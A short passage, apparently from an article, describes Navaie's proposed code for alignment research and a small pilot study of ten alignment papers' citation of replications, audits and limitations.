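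The code is a proposal, and Navaie has so far tested only parts of the argument for it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie alone classified the papers, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in some detail. To turn those passages into reopening criteria, researchers would also have to say which change in the models, data or test should lead someone to try again.
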